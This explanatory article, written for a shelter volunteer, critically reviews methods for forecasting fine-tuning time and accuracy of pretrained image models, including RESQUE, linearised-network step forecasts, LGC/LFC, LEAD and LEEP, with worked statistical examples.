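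### Scoring a model for a new task

The volunteer's problem is a new set of classes, so there are no old and new averages for "beagle" to compare. For this case Sangarya and Kim use a different formula under the same name. To score one of her models, the volunteer would:

1. replace the old head with one for 37 breeds and train the model on her photographs for one epoch;
2. run the photographs through the model again and save the features;
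3. use *k-means*, a standard clustering method, to sort the features into 37 clusters;
4. measure how well the clusters match the breeds, and subtract the result from one.

K-means starts with one centre per cluster, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, then repeats the last two steps. Sangarya and Kim use the labels to start from class averages, but found that two ways of starting without labels gave similar clusters.

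The measure of the match is the *adjusted Rand index*, which Hubert and Arabie introduced in 1985. It looks at pairs of images and asks whether images of the same class end up in the same cluster. Take three images of class A and three of class B, and suppose the clusters are {A, A, A, B} and {B, B}. Six images make 15 pairs:

- 6 pairs share a class (three in A and three in B);
- 7 pairs share a cluster (six in the large one and one in the small one);
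- 4 pairs share both (the three A pairs and the pair of Bs in the small cluster).

Some pairs would share both by luck. Six of the 15 pairs share a class, so 7 pairs chosen at random would include 7 × 6/15 = 2.8 of them on average. The index compares the actual excess over chance with the largest possible excess, taking the maximum as the average of 6 and 7:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{pairs sharing both} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} = 0.32$$

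RESQUE is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. If the stray B moved to the other cluster, the index would be 1 and RESQUE would be 0. Random clusters would have an index of about 0 and a RESQUE of about 1. A low RESQUE means the classes are already well separated, so the model should need fewer epochs.

This version of the estimate requires an epoch of training, so it isn't available "before any computation is performed", as the paper claims. One epoch takes relatively little compute if the full run takes 26, but it affects what the score measures. With batches of 256, an epoch is 196 steps for CIFAR-10 but only about 14 for the shelter dataset, so the same model would have more steps to learn to separate the classes of the larger dataset.

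One epoch of training also shows the beginning of the learning curve. A model whose classes are well separated by then either started with suitable features or learned quickly, and RESQUE doesn't distinguish between the two. The obvious alternative predictor is the model's test accuracy after the same epoch, which needs no clustering, but Sangarya and Kim don't test it.

### Results for seven or eight sources

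To test the score on new tasks, Sangarya and Kim trained copies of a network on different source datasets and fine-tuned all the layers of each copy on the same target. The sources included CIFAR-100, Food-101, house numbers, traffic signs (GTSRB), clothes, handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger set of handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST). They counted the epochs to a fixed test accuracy and averaged over three runs. The correlations between RESQUE and epochs were:

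| Network and target | Sources | Pearson (95% interval) | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.86 (0.30 to 0.98) | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 0.75 (−0.01 to 0.96) | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 7 | 0.93 (0.59 to 0.99) | 0.75 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.93 (0.65 to 0.99) | 0.83 |

The number of sources follows from the list of datasets, and the p-values agree with it. A Pearson coefficient of 0.86 has the reported p-value of 0.012 when there are about seven points. With so few, the coefficients are very uncertain. The usual way to find a 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is to calculate

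$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

and convert both ends back with the tanh function. For $r$ = 0.86 and $n$ = 7, this is 1.29 ± 0.98, and the ends convert to 0.30 and 0.98. The true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. For CIFAR-100 the interval just includes zero.

The rank correlations look better. With seven sources, a Spearman coefficient of 0.96 means that RESQUE ranked them correctly except for one swapped pair of neighbours. That is a good result, but parts of the ranking are easy to guess. Most people would guess, without a score, that a network trained on CIFAR-100's colour photographs is a better start for CIFAR-10 than one trained on handwritten digits. A harder test would use several photograph collections that look equally promising as sources.

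The gradient and weight-change results add little independent support. Sangarya and Kim sum both quantities over all of retraining, so a run with more epochs will usually have larger totals. A score that correlates with epochs should therefore correlate with these totals too.

### Higher cutoffs and long runs

For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, Sangarya and Kim counted the epochs needed to reach three levels of accuracy. They don't state the levels, which makes the counts hard to compare with those from other studies. At the lowest level, the number of epochs rose roughly linearly with RESQUE. At higher levels, sources with high scores needed many more epochs, while those with low scores needed only a few more.

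Their explanation is that a model that starts with unsuitable features lacks useful knowledge and also has trouble learning new features, so it takes much longer to gain the last few points of accuracy. That is plausible, but the training recipe may account for some of the widening. For ResNet-18, the learning rate started at 0.0001 and fell tenfold after epochs 40, 70 and 90. A model that passed the cutoff at epoch 35 did all its learning at the full rate, while one that was still slightly short after epoch 90 had to continue at a thousandth of that rate and could easily need dozens of extra epochs.

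The stopping rule could make some of the epoch counts too low. Training also ended at epoch 25 if accuracy was within half a percentage point of the cutoff, or at epoch 50 if it was within one point. With a cutoff of 90%, training would stop at epoch 25 for a model at 89.6%, even if the last 0.4 points would have taken another 30 epochs. Some of the vision transformers never reached the highest level, so they have no true epoch count for it.

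If the relationship is a curve, Spearman's coefficient will be higher than Pearson's, as it is for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The similarity score can still be used to choose the quickest source, but a straight line fitted to past runs will give poor estimates of the number of epochs. Its estimates will be furthest off for the slowest models, where a mistake wastes the most training time.

### Comparing different networks

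Sangarya and Kim call RESQUE "model/architecture-agnostic", meaning that it works for convolutional networks such as ResNet as well as for transformers. The correlations support this if the volunteer compares sources *within* one design. They don't support comparing designs. These are the approximate ranges in the charts for the same target, CIFAR-10:

| Network | RESQUE | Most epochs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
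| ResNet-18 | 0.50 to 0.65 | about 150 |
| ViT | 0.76 to 0.84 | about 40 |

Every vision transformer had a worse score than every ResNet-18, but no transformer needed as many epochs as the slowest ResNets. If the volunteer pooled the two groups, she would conclude that the transformers would be slower, which would be wrong for many pairs. The networks also differed in input image size, optimiser and learning rate, any of which could change the number of epochs or the clusters.

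Scores aren't comparable between targets either. ResNet-18's scores were about 0.16 to 0.24 on traffic signs and 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 runs took about 40 to 100 epochs, fewer than the slowest runs on CIFAR-10, although their scores were much higher.

Sangarya found a similar problem in his thesis, which used an earlier formula much like ARM. On the same noisy images, ResNet-18 had higher scores than ResNet-34, a deeper network with the same kind of layers. He explains that each layer of a shallow network does more of the processing, so its responses shift further. The volunteer's four downloads probably have different designs, so she can't use RESQUE to predict which will be quickest to fine-tune unless she has past runs for each design.

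### Similar tasks or better source models

The source datasets in these experiments differ in how much a network learns from them, as well as in their similarity to the target. A network can classify MNIST's digits without learning much, but it has to learn about colour and texture to classify Food-101's hundred kinds of dish. A network trained on Food-101 may need fewer epochs to fine-tune on CIFAR-10 because the tasks are similar or because it has better features for almost any photograph. In Barnett's language models, longer pretraining alone reduced the number of fine-tuning epochs, although the relation between the tasks hadn't changed.

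Both causes affect RESQUE, since better features of either kind make the classes easier to separate. If the volunteer only wants a forecast, she doesn't need to know which cause is responsible. But the correlations then show that the separation of the classes after one epoch predicts the number of epochs, not that *task similarity* does.

STL-10 could have helped to separate the effect of task similarity from that of model quality. It shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but has few labelled training images. Sangarya and Kim left out the ResNets they trained on it because the networks overfitted and had low accuracy. Those networks would have combined a very similar source task with poor training. A cleaner test would be to save copies of one network at several stages of its training on a single source dataset. The similarity of the datasets would stay fixed, so any change in RESQUE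 and in epochs would come from the model.

Scoring a network with random weights would also help. Sangarya and Kim show that a ResNet-18 pretrained on Food-101 needs far fewer epochs to learn CIFAR-10 than one trained from scratch, but they don't report a RESQUE value for the network with random weights. With that value, the volunteer could see whether a bad enough score predicts that pretraining will save no time.

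### The accuracy chart

Sangarya and Kim also say that RESQUE accurately estimates how well a model can do on a new task. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned it for the same number of epochs on each of eight other datasets, and compared its best test accuracy on each dataset with the RESQUE score. Accuracy rose almost linearly as the score fell.

All eight points have the same source model, so differences between the target datasets produce much of this pattern. Almost any network will separate MNIST's ten digits into clean clusters after an epoch, while Food-101 has 101 classes that a network can confuse. RESQUE may just be measuring how hard each dataset is. A shelter with one dataset and several models can learn little from the chart about which model will be the most accurate.

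### Forecasts for runs outside the fit

A correlation is calculated from finished runs. Forecasting a new run requires fitting a formula to old runs and applying it to one that wasn't used in the fit. Sangarya and Kim didn't do this for any pair of tasks. The closest evidence comes from the earlier work on noisy images.

Sangarya and colleagues fitted a straight line between ARM and epochs using three networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and VGG16) and used it to predict the epochs for a fourth, MobileNetV2. They first retrained MobileNetV2 on the weakest noise to find a starting value for the line, then predicted the epochs for six stronger levels. They also fitted one line to the two weakest and two strongest noise levels for all four networks and predicted the three levels in between. They describe the predictions as fairly close and show them in a chart, but give no average error. Every prediction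 was too high, which they see as an advantage because a training budget based on the predictions would be conservative.

In his thesis, Sangarya also tested three sizes of ResNet on images of house numbers. He retrained each network on the weakest and strongest of 12 noise levels and used the results to predict those for the ten levels in between. As with MobileNetV2, he needed at least one retraining run for each network before he could predict the rest.

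That makes the method usable for a company that retrains the same model every time its cameras change. It helps the volunteer much less, because she plans to fine-tune each model once and would have to finish the run she wanted to predict before she had a starting value. Estimating the number of epochs for noise levels between two known ones is also an easy case. The number rises fairly steadily with the noise, so a line fitted to the noise level itself might have predicted it just as well.

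The forecasts for the four networks also depend on unusually small learning rates, mostly around 0.00001 or lower, which the researchers chose so that training would be smooth and they could count epochs finely. Sangarya writes that this gave higher correlations than the standard training recipe and concludes that knowing the right learning rate for each model would improve the estimates. His tables show higher correlations with the small rates only for Gaussian noise, where three of the four networks improved and one was unchanged. For blur and salt-and-pepper noise, all eight correlations were lower.

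A few past runs can correct a forecast that is off by a constant factor, but a curved relationship is harder to correct. Suppose the volunteer has fine-tuned one network design from four sources (the numbers are invented, but epochs rise faster at high scores, as in the CIFAR-10 results):

| Source | RESQUE | Actual epochs | Forecast from the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 40 | −7 |
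| B | 0.55 | 50 | 67 |
| C | 0.60 | 80 | 106 |
| D | 0.65 | 150 | 97 |

She leaves out each source in turn, fits a straight line to the other three, and uses the line to predict the number of epochs for the source she left out. Across the four sources, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.94, but the score improves the forecasts far less than a correlation of 0.94 suggests. The forecasts are wrong by 36 epochs on average, and one is negative. If she had ignored RESQUE and always guessed the average number of epochs for the other three sources, her mean error would have been 47 epochs.

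Someone could run the same check on the seven ResNet-18 sources, since Sangarya and Kim have published their code. Comparing the resulting error in epochs with the error from guessing the average would show how much the score improves the estimate. Seven sources are too few for a precise answer, but the check would be more informative about forecasting than another correlation.

### Feature shift in prostate scans

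Newer models raise the same question outside ordinary photographs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, studied two models pretrained on thousands of prostate MRI scans. ProFound is a masked autoencoder, while ProViCNet learned contrastively, with guidance from tumours that biopsies had confirmed. The researchers adapted both to five tasks:

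- grading how suspicious a scan looks (classification);
- outlining tumours (segmentation);
- sharpening low-resolution scans;
- correcting the distortion that air in the rectum causes;
- turning one type of MRI image into another.

They measured how far the features had moved between the pretrained model and the fine-tuned one, with a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(\text{before}, \text{before}) + \bar{k}(\text{after}, \text{after}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{before}, \text{after})$$

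Each $\bar k$ is the average similarity between two sets of features, where vectors $u$ and $v$ have a similarity of $e^{-\|u-v\|^2}$. If fine-tuning does not change the features, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. For a single image whose only feature changes from 0 to 1, the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26.

They also recorded the GPU-hours for fine-tuning and for training the same network from scratch. These are the seven combinations for which they state the feature shift as a number:

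| Model and task | Feature shift | Hours, fine-tuning | Hours, from scratch | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProFound, distortion correction | 0.006 | 6.4 | 20.7 | 31% |
| ProFound, segmentation | 0.543 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 50% |
| ProFound, classification | 0.803 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 72% |
| ProViCNet, segmentation | 0.005 | 10.8 | 27.6 | 39% |
| ProViCNet, image translation | 0.047 | 11.8 | 27.6 | 43% |
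| ProViCNet, classification | 0.107 | 8.2 | 18.4 | 45% |
| ProViCNet, distortion correction | 0.781 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 50% |

(The paper prints the ratios as 0.31%, 0.50% and so on, but they are fractions, not percentages.)

Within each model, pretraining saved a smaller share of training time on tasks with a larger shift. The exception was ProViCNet's sharpening task, which had the highest ratio of that model's five tasks, 54%, although distortion correction had the largest shift. The same task can also change one model's features much more than another's. Distortion correction hardly changed the features of ProFound, which had learned to restore missing parts of images, but greatly changed those of ProViCNet.

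GPU-hours, however, do not measure how many epochs a model needs to reach a target accuracy. The learning-rate schedule covers 100 epochs, and Huang and colleagues mention no accuracy cutoff. For each model, three tasks have identical times for training from scratch, which suggests that the runs had a fixed length. Some of the reduction in GPU-hours may therefore come from faster epochs, since the researchers froze parts of the pretrained networks. They report freezing ProFound's whole encoder, the part that computes the features. But a frozen encoder would give the same features before and after fine-tuning, so every shift for ProFound would be zero. Either some of the encoder's weights changed or the features came from another part of the network.

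Even without these doubts, the feature shift couldn't be used to forecast training time, because calculating it requires the fine-tuned model, and by then the volunteer would already know how long training took. The shift can still help explain why one task took longer than another. Measured after the first epoch, it might predict the rest of a run, much as RESQUE is meant to do, but Huang and colleagues measured it only at the end.

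## Estimating the number of steps from the model's gradients

RESQUE can rank models by training time, but the volunteer needs finished runs to convert its values into epochs. Zancato and colleagues predict the number of steps directly. They calculate how the training loss would fall if the network were a much simpler kind of model, then find the step at which the loss crosses a threshold. The method needs no past runs and doesn't update any weights.

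### A simpler model near the pretrained weights

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but a small enough change in the weights changes the output almost in proportion. The *gradient* of an output lists these proportions, one for each weight. If the output for a photograph is 0.30, its gradient for one weight is 2, and training raises that weight by 0.01, the new output should be about 0.32. For all the weights together:

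$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ are the pretrained weights, $w$ are the current weights, and $f_w(x)$ is the output on image $x$. Replacing the network with this formula is called *linearising* it. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their starting values, so it is better suited to fine-tuning, where they usually move little, than to training from scratch.

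In a linearised model the gradients never change, so a single table determines how training on each photograph affects the outputs for all the others. The entry for photographs $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their gradients:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_i) \cdot \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_j)$$

Suppose a tiny network has two weights and one output, which should be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The gradient of the output is (1, 2) for a cat photograph and (1, −2) for a dog photograph. The dot product of each gradient with itself is 5, and the dot product of the two gradients is −3. The minus sign means that raising the cat's output lowers the dog's. This matches the labels, so the network learns them quickly. If both photographs had the same label, their steps would partly cancel and learning would be a quarter as fast.

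"One up, one down" and "both up" are the *eigenvectors* of this table, and their speeds, 8 and 2, are its *eigenvalues*. A table for thousands of photographs has thousands of such patterns. If the loss is the squared error, it falls as a sum of exponentials:

$$L_t = \sum_k (\delta y \cdot v_k)^2\, e^{-2\eta\lambda_k t}$$

The vector $\delta y$ holds the initial errors (label minus output), $v_k$ and $\lambda_k$ are the $k$-th eigenvector and eigenvalue, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $t$ is the number of steps. The squared term is the part of the initial loss in pattern $k$.

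Suppose two models both start with a loss of 1 and have only two patterns. The loss in the fast pattern decays at a rate of 0.1 per step, and the loss in the slow pattern decays at 0.001.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial loss in the fast pattern | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Initial loss in the slow pattern | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Steps to a loss of 0.2 | about 22 | about 1,500 |
| Steps to a loss of 0.05 | about 690 | about 2,890 |

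After 22 steps, the fast part of model A's error has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and the slow part is still about 0.1. The slow part of model B's error has hardly fallen. Both models learn each pattern at the same speed, so the whole difference comes from how their errors are split between fast and slow patterns.

Task similarity can then be defined precisely as how well a target task's labels line up with the patterns the model learns quickly. Like the OTDD and Task2Vec, this measure depends on the labels as well as the images. Any model learns random labels slowly because they spread the error evenly over all the patterns.

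Even with this definition, how much faster the closer task is depends on the target loss. Model A reaches a loss of 0.2 almost 70 times as fast as model B, but a loss of 0.05 only about four times as fast, because by then both models' progress depends on learning the slow pattern.

### The algorithm and its shortcuts

To make a forecast for one of her models, the volunteer would:

1. run her photographs through the pretrained model and record the outputs;
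2. compute the gradients and the table of their products;
3. choose the learning rate, using the effective rate if she trains with momentum;
4. simulate how the outputs change over a fixed number of steps;
5. calculate the loss at each step and find where it first comes within a chosen margin of the final loss.

The sum of exponentials applies to squared error with *full-batch* training, where every step uses all the images. Most classifiers instead use *cross-entropy*, which is based on the logarithm of the correct label's probability. There is generally no such formula for cross-entropy, so a program has to solve the underlying equation numerically. *Stochastic* training, which uses a small batch for each step, adds noise. Zancato and colleagues estimate the size of the noise once, at the start, and reduce it as the errors shrink. When they kept it constant, the predicted error levelled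 off above zero, although the real error reached zero.

Simulating outputs takes far less computation than simulating weights. The main tests used up to 750 images in five classes, which makes at most 3,750 outputs, whereas the networks have millions of weights. Simulating outputs is also more accurate, since the linearised model's outputs stayed close to the real ones even though its weights drifted well away.

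The gradients are still a problem because each has as many numbers as the network has weights. Zancato and colleagues shorten them by *random projection*, which takes the dot product of each gradient with a set of random vectors, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and keeps only the results. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. In their test, it halved the computing time and cut storage a hundredfold.

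The number of entries in the table still grows with the square of the number of outputs. The shelter's 3,680 photographs and 37 breeds make 136,160 outputs, so the table would have 18.5 billion entries, about 1,300 times as many as for 750 images in five classes. The volunteer would have to extrapolate from a subset of her photographs.

Zancato and colleagues found that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_k = ck^{-s}$. If $s$ were 1, the network would learn the hundredth pattern a hundred times more slowly than the first. They estimate $c$ and $s$ from a subset of the data, with a small correction because small subsets make the curve too flat. To estimate the amount of loss in each pattern, they keep the subset's first 100 values and fit another power law to the rest, so that the total matches the initial loss on the full dataset.

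They used this method to predict the loss curve for 1,000 images from 100, and for 4,000 from 1,000. Both forecasts correctly showed slower training on the larger set, and the second was more accurate. But the extrapolation works only for squared error, so the volunteer would have to fine-tune with that loss or accept a rougher estimate.

### How close the forecasts came

To test the forecasts, Zancato and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks on small tasks from seven datasets. Each task had five random classes with up to 150 images per class, and each run lasted 150 steps. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within 13% of the actual number of steps for full-batch training and within 20% for stochastic training. Forecasting was 30 to 45 times as fast as training and didn't need a GPU.

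The errors depended on the threshold and the learning rate. These are the average errors over the seven datasets, in steps, for full-batch training:

| Loss to reach | Learning rate 0.001 or lower | Learning rate 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 40% of the final loss | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Within 10% | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Within 1% | 7.6 | 13.9 |

The largest error was 21 steps, for aircraft at the strictest threshold and the higher learning rate. That is 14% of the entire 150-step run, so the 13% figure can't be correct for that case. Errors rose slightly with smaller batches and with more images. The linear approximation worked better without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and with the network's batch-normalisation statistics frozen. Forecasts could therefore be less accurate for ordinary training, which usually includes augmentation and updates those statistics.

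The forecasts are less useful than the percentages suggest because training time is defined by a threshold relative to the loss at step 150, even if the model has learned little by then. In the example above, the loss at step 150 is 0.09 for model A and 0.77 for model B. If "within 10%" means 10% above the final loss, A gets there in about 67 steps and B in about 55, so B looks faster even though it learns much more slowly. If it means 10% of the initial loss, the times are 23 and 33 steps. Either way, most of the difference between a 22-step model and a 1,500-step model disappears.

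Zancato and colleagues chose this threshold because a fixed one would be trivial to reach on some datasets and impossible to reach on others. Their threshold also hides some errors in the forecast. On some datasets the predicted loss curve was visibly wrong near the end, but the predicted time was still accurate because the predicted and actual curves flattened at about the same time. A forecast of when the loss would reach a fixed level would have been less accurate.

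The shelter cares about accuracy on new photographs, but these forecasts are of the loss on training images. The algorithm can also predict training accuracy. A linearised model could in principle give outputs for new photographs, but Zancato and colleagues didn't use it to forecast test accuracy. They also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple guess, such as the average time for the other tasks. Because every run ended at step 150, such a guess couldn't have been very far off.

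Errors were higher for photographs of surfaces, where the task is to recognise materials by their texture. This is probably because the task differs from what the network learned on ImageNet, so the features have to change more and the linear approximation becomes less accurate. If so, the method is least reliable for dissimilar tasks, where the volunteer would most want a warning. The evidence for this is weak, because the errors for surfaces are not unusually large in the comparison of thresholds.

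### Two scores for choosing a model

Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, turned the same mathematics into scores that only rank models. At the very start of training, the loss falls in proportion to $\delta y^{\top}\Theta\,\delta y$, which is large when the errors lie in the fast patterns. The *label-gradient correlation* (LGC) uses the labels in place of the errors:

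$$\text{LGC} = y^{\top}\Theta\, y = \sum_{i,j} \Theta_{ij} K_{ij}$$

$K_{ij}$ is 1 if photographs $i$ and $j$ have the same label and −1 if they don't. A model therefore scores well if photographs of the same breed have similar gradients and photographs of different breeds don't. In practice, the researchers take the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two tables, so that large gradients alone don't raise a model's score. The *label-feature correlation* (LFC) replaces the gradients with features, which are much faster to compute.

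The initial speed at which the loss falls is a poor predictor of the number of steps. Model A's loss initially falls about eight times as fast as model B's, but A reaches 0.2 almost 70 times as fast. Ranking models by initial speed can also put them in the wrong order. A model with 70% of its loss in the fast pattern and 30% in the slow one starts faster than a model whose whole loss decays at 0.05 per step, but it needs about 405 steps to reach 0.2, compared with 32 for the other model.

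Another weakness of LFC is that it depends on where zero lies on the feature scale. Suppose a model has one feature, equal to 1 for two cats and −1 for two dogs. Its LFC is 1, the maximum. If the feature is 0 for the dogs instead, a linear head can separate the classes just as well, but LFC drops to 0.58.

Deshpande and colleagues also expect these scores to predict accuracy. For one kind of very wide network with random initial weights, theory gives a bound on test error that is lower when the labels line up with the patterns the network learns quickly. Pretrained networks don't meet the conditions for this bound, so the researchers treat it as a rule of thumb and test the scores by experiment.

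They trained 30 models, using two network designs and eight source datasets, from aerial photographs to food. The targets were eight complete datasets, including Oxford-IIIT Pets, and smaller samples of these and three others. They computed the scores from at most 25 images per class. LFC had the highest average Spearman correlation with fine-tuned accuracy of the methods they compared. Fine-tuning the models in the order given by LFC, LGC or LEEP would find the best one in fewer than seven tries on average, compared with 15.5 in random order.

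On the complete datasets, the three scores required very different amounts of computation. One unit here is the time to fine-tune a single ResNet-101 from ImageNet:

| Method | Scoring all 30 models | Fine-tuning the top three | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEEP | 0.02 | 5.01 | 5.03 |
| LFC | 0.41 | 5.15 | 5.56 |
| LGC | 8.65 | 3.89 | 12.54 |
| Fine-tuning all 30 | none | 48.17 | 48.17 |

LGC is closest to the theory, but scoring with it takes longer than fine-tuning eight copies of the ImageNet model. It isn't worth the time when LFC and LEEP choose models about as well. For a shelter with only four candidates, LGC would save little or no time.

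In the same experiment, similarity clearly helped on a target of aerial photographs. The model trained on other aerial photographs had the highest LFC, and its features already grouped images by class before fine-tuning. But with the complete training sets, another source beat ImageNet on only three of the eight targets, and Pets was not one of them.

*LEAD* uses the linearised equation to predict a model's outputs after fine-tuning and ranks models by the predicted loss. On 24 convolutional networks and ten datasets, the weighted Kendall correlation between its rankings and accuracy averaged about 0.75. It departs from the theory by using gradients only from a new, randomly initialised head, so the pretrained weights affect the gradients only through their features. It also averages the eigenvalues within each class, which discards the information that separates models A and B, since both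 have the same two rates. LEAD doesn't predict a number of steps, because the length of simulated training is a setting chosen for good rankings.

### Whether fine-tuning is close to linear

All these methods assume that a fine-tuned network behaves roughly like its linearised version. One way to check this is to train both and compare their accuracy, as *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) did with a ResNet-50. The plain linearised model's test error was typically 47% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes to the loss, the network and the training method reduced the gap to 12%.

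They also measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss, which reflects how unequal the learning speeds are. This ratio fell from 1,482 to 180 during training in one ordinary network, but it can't change in a linearised model with squared error. A forecast based on the initial speeds should therefore become less reliable in longer runs. The shelter's run would be longer than the 150-step runs in Zancato and colleagues' main tests, at about 370 steps if it took 26 epochs, the average for fine-tuning in Kornblith and colleagues' work.

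Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, repeated the comparison with a vision transformer. They trained its last seven attention blocks, in either the ordinary or the linearised form, and got these accuracies (%), with the datasets listed from nearest to ImageNet to furthest:

| Target | New head only | Linearised | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
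| Caltech-256 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| MIT Indoor | 87.8 | 88.4 | 86.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 94.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.7 | 91.6 | 84.8 |
| CUB Birds | 87.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Aircraft | 58.2 | 60.5 | 77.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 57.4 | 71.3 | 75.6 |

The linearised model beat ordinary fine-tuning on the five nearest datasets, but so did retraining only the head, so those datasets are a weak test. The last two rows are more informative because the features had to change, and there the linearised model fell short of ordinary fine-tuning by 17.2 points on aircraft and 4.3 on cars. This agrees with the larger forecasting errors on textures. The pattern is good news for the shelter, whose photographs resemble ImageNet, but Liu and colleagues compared accuracy and didn't predict training times.

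Most tests since 2024 have used language models, often with *low-rank fine-tuning* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small corrections to them. These corrections change the network only slightly, which makes a linear approximation more accurate. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) reports relative squared errors between roughly 0.00001 and 0.001 when the weights moved by 0.05% to 0.25%. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found negligible errors in models with 7 to 34 billion weights. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) trained only selected weights and found nearly linear behaviour on most tasks.

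The approximation also becomes less accurate at larger learning rates in language models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a more detailed, second-order approximation to predict how much fine-tuning would raise the loss on the original pretraining data. The prediction was close at small fine-tuning learning rates but overestimated the increase more as the rate grew.

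These results make a linear forecast for low-rank fine-tuning plausible. But they concern the outputs or loss after the weights have moved a certain distance, and the volunteer wants to know how many steps that movement takes. No one seems to have tested step forecasts directly on a current vision transformer yet.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, come closer to a forecast made before training. They applied low-rank fine-tuning to RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, and added a penalty that kept it near its pretrained state. From just 32 training examples, they computed the table of gradient products and its *condition number*, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to both. These are the results when they trained one type of weight in three layers:

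| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after 10 epochs | Time to compute the table | Time to fine-tune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2,320 | 73.3% | 33 s | 187 s |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 451 | 83.6% | 63 s | 794 s |
| Yelp (reviews) | 39 | 88.2% | 245 s | 46,096 s |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 10 | 89.5% | 55 s | 1,541 s |

The order is perfect, but there are only four tasks, and they differ in difficulty. Within a task, the condition number was much less informative. On Yelp, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. They attribute these mismatches to the constant, which they kept fixed although it should vary with the type and number of trained weights. The condition number also doesn't depend on the labels. Models A and B have the same two learning speeds, so they would have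 the same condition number, even though one reaches a loss of 0.2 in 22 steps and the other takes 1,500.

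## Predicting the accuracy one model will reach on different tasks

Suppose the volunteer has chosen the ImageNet model. Besides naming the breed, it might tell young animals from old ones, spot eye infections or recognise which room a photograph shows. Each of these is a different target task, and she wants to know which ones the model will do well.

Using the same model for every task removes the differences between networks that complicate other comparisons. But the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in their similarity to ImageNet, so a score can appear to predict accuracy well when it only reflects how easy each task is.

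### LEEP on 200 tasks

*LEEP* includes a large test of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues made 200 target tasks from CIFAR-100 by drawing between 2 and 100 of its classes at random and using all the training images in them. They fine-tuned the same two pretrained networks on every task for 100 epochs. They then repeated the test with small target sets, and in one case replaced 15% of the labels with wrong ones. These are the Pearson correlations between each score and test accuracy after fine-tuning:

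| Target tasks | LEEP, ImageNet model | LEEP, CIFAR-10 model | H-score, ImageNet model | H-score, CIFAR-10 model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 100 CIFAR-100 classes, all images | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 CIFAR-100 classes, 50 images each | 0.76 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| 4 Fashion-MNIST classes, 30 images each | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 5 CIFAR-100 classes, 50 images each, 15% wrong labels | 0.35 | not tested | 0.06 | not tested |

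LEEP seems to predict accuracy almost perfectly on large target sets, but sometimes only weakly on small ones. A correlation of 0.40, for instance, means that a straight line fitted to the scores accounts for only 16% of the variation in accuracy.

The H-score columns show that accuracy on the small tasks was sometimes predictable. For the CIFAR-10 model, which has only ten source labels for LEEP to use, the H-score predicted accuracy much better than LEEP. For the ImageNet model, the H-score was useless on every small task, probably because a ResNet-18 has more features (512) than these tasks had images (at most 250). The CIFAR-10 network has only 64 features.

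### The number of classes

The correlations in the top row have a simpler explanation than similarity. On *k* equally common classes, a useless model has a LEEP score of −log *k* and guessing gives an accuracy of 1/*k*, so both fall as the number of classes grows:

| Classes | LEEP of a useless model | Accuracy from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.69 | 50% |
| 5 | −1.61 | 20% |
| 20 | −3.00 | 5% |
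| 100 | −4.61 | 1% |

The last two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.89, even though the model has learned nothing about any of the tasks. A correlation above 0.94 across tasks with 2 to 100 classes is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. The RESQUE accuracy chart has a similar weakness.

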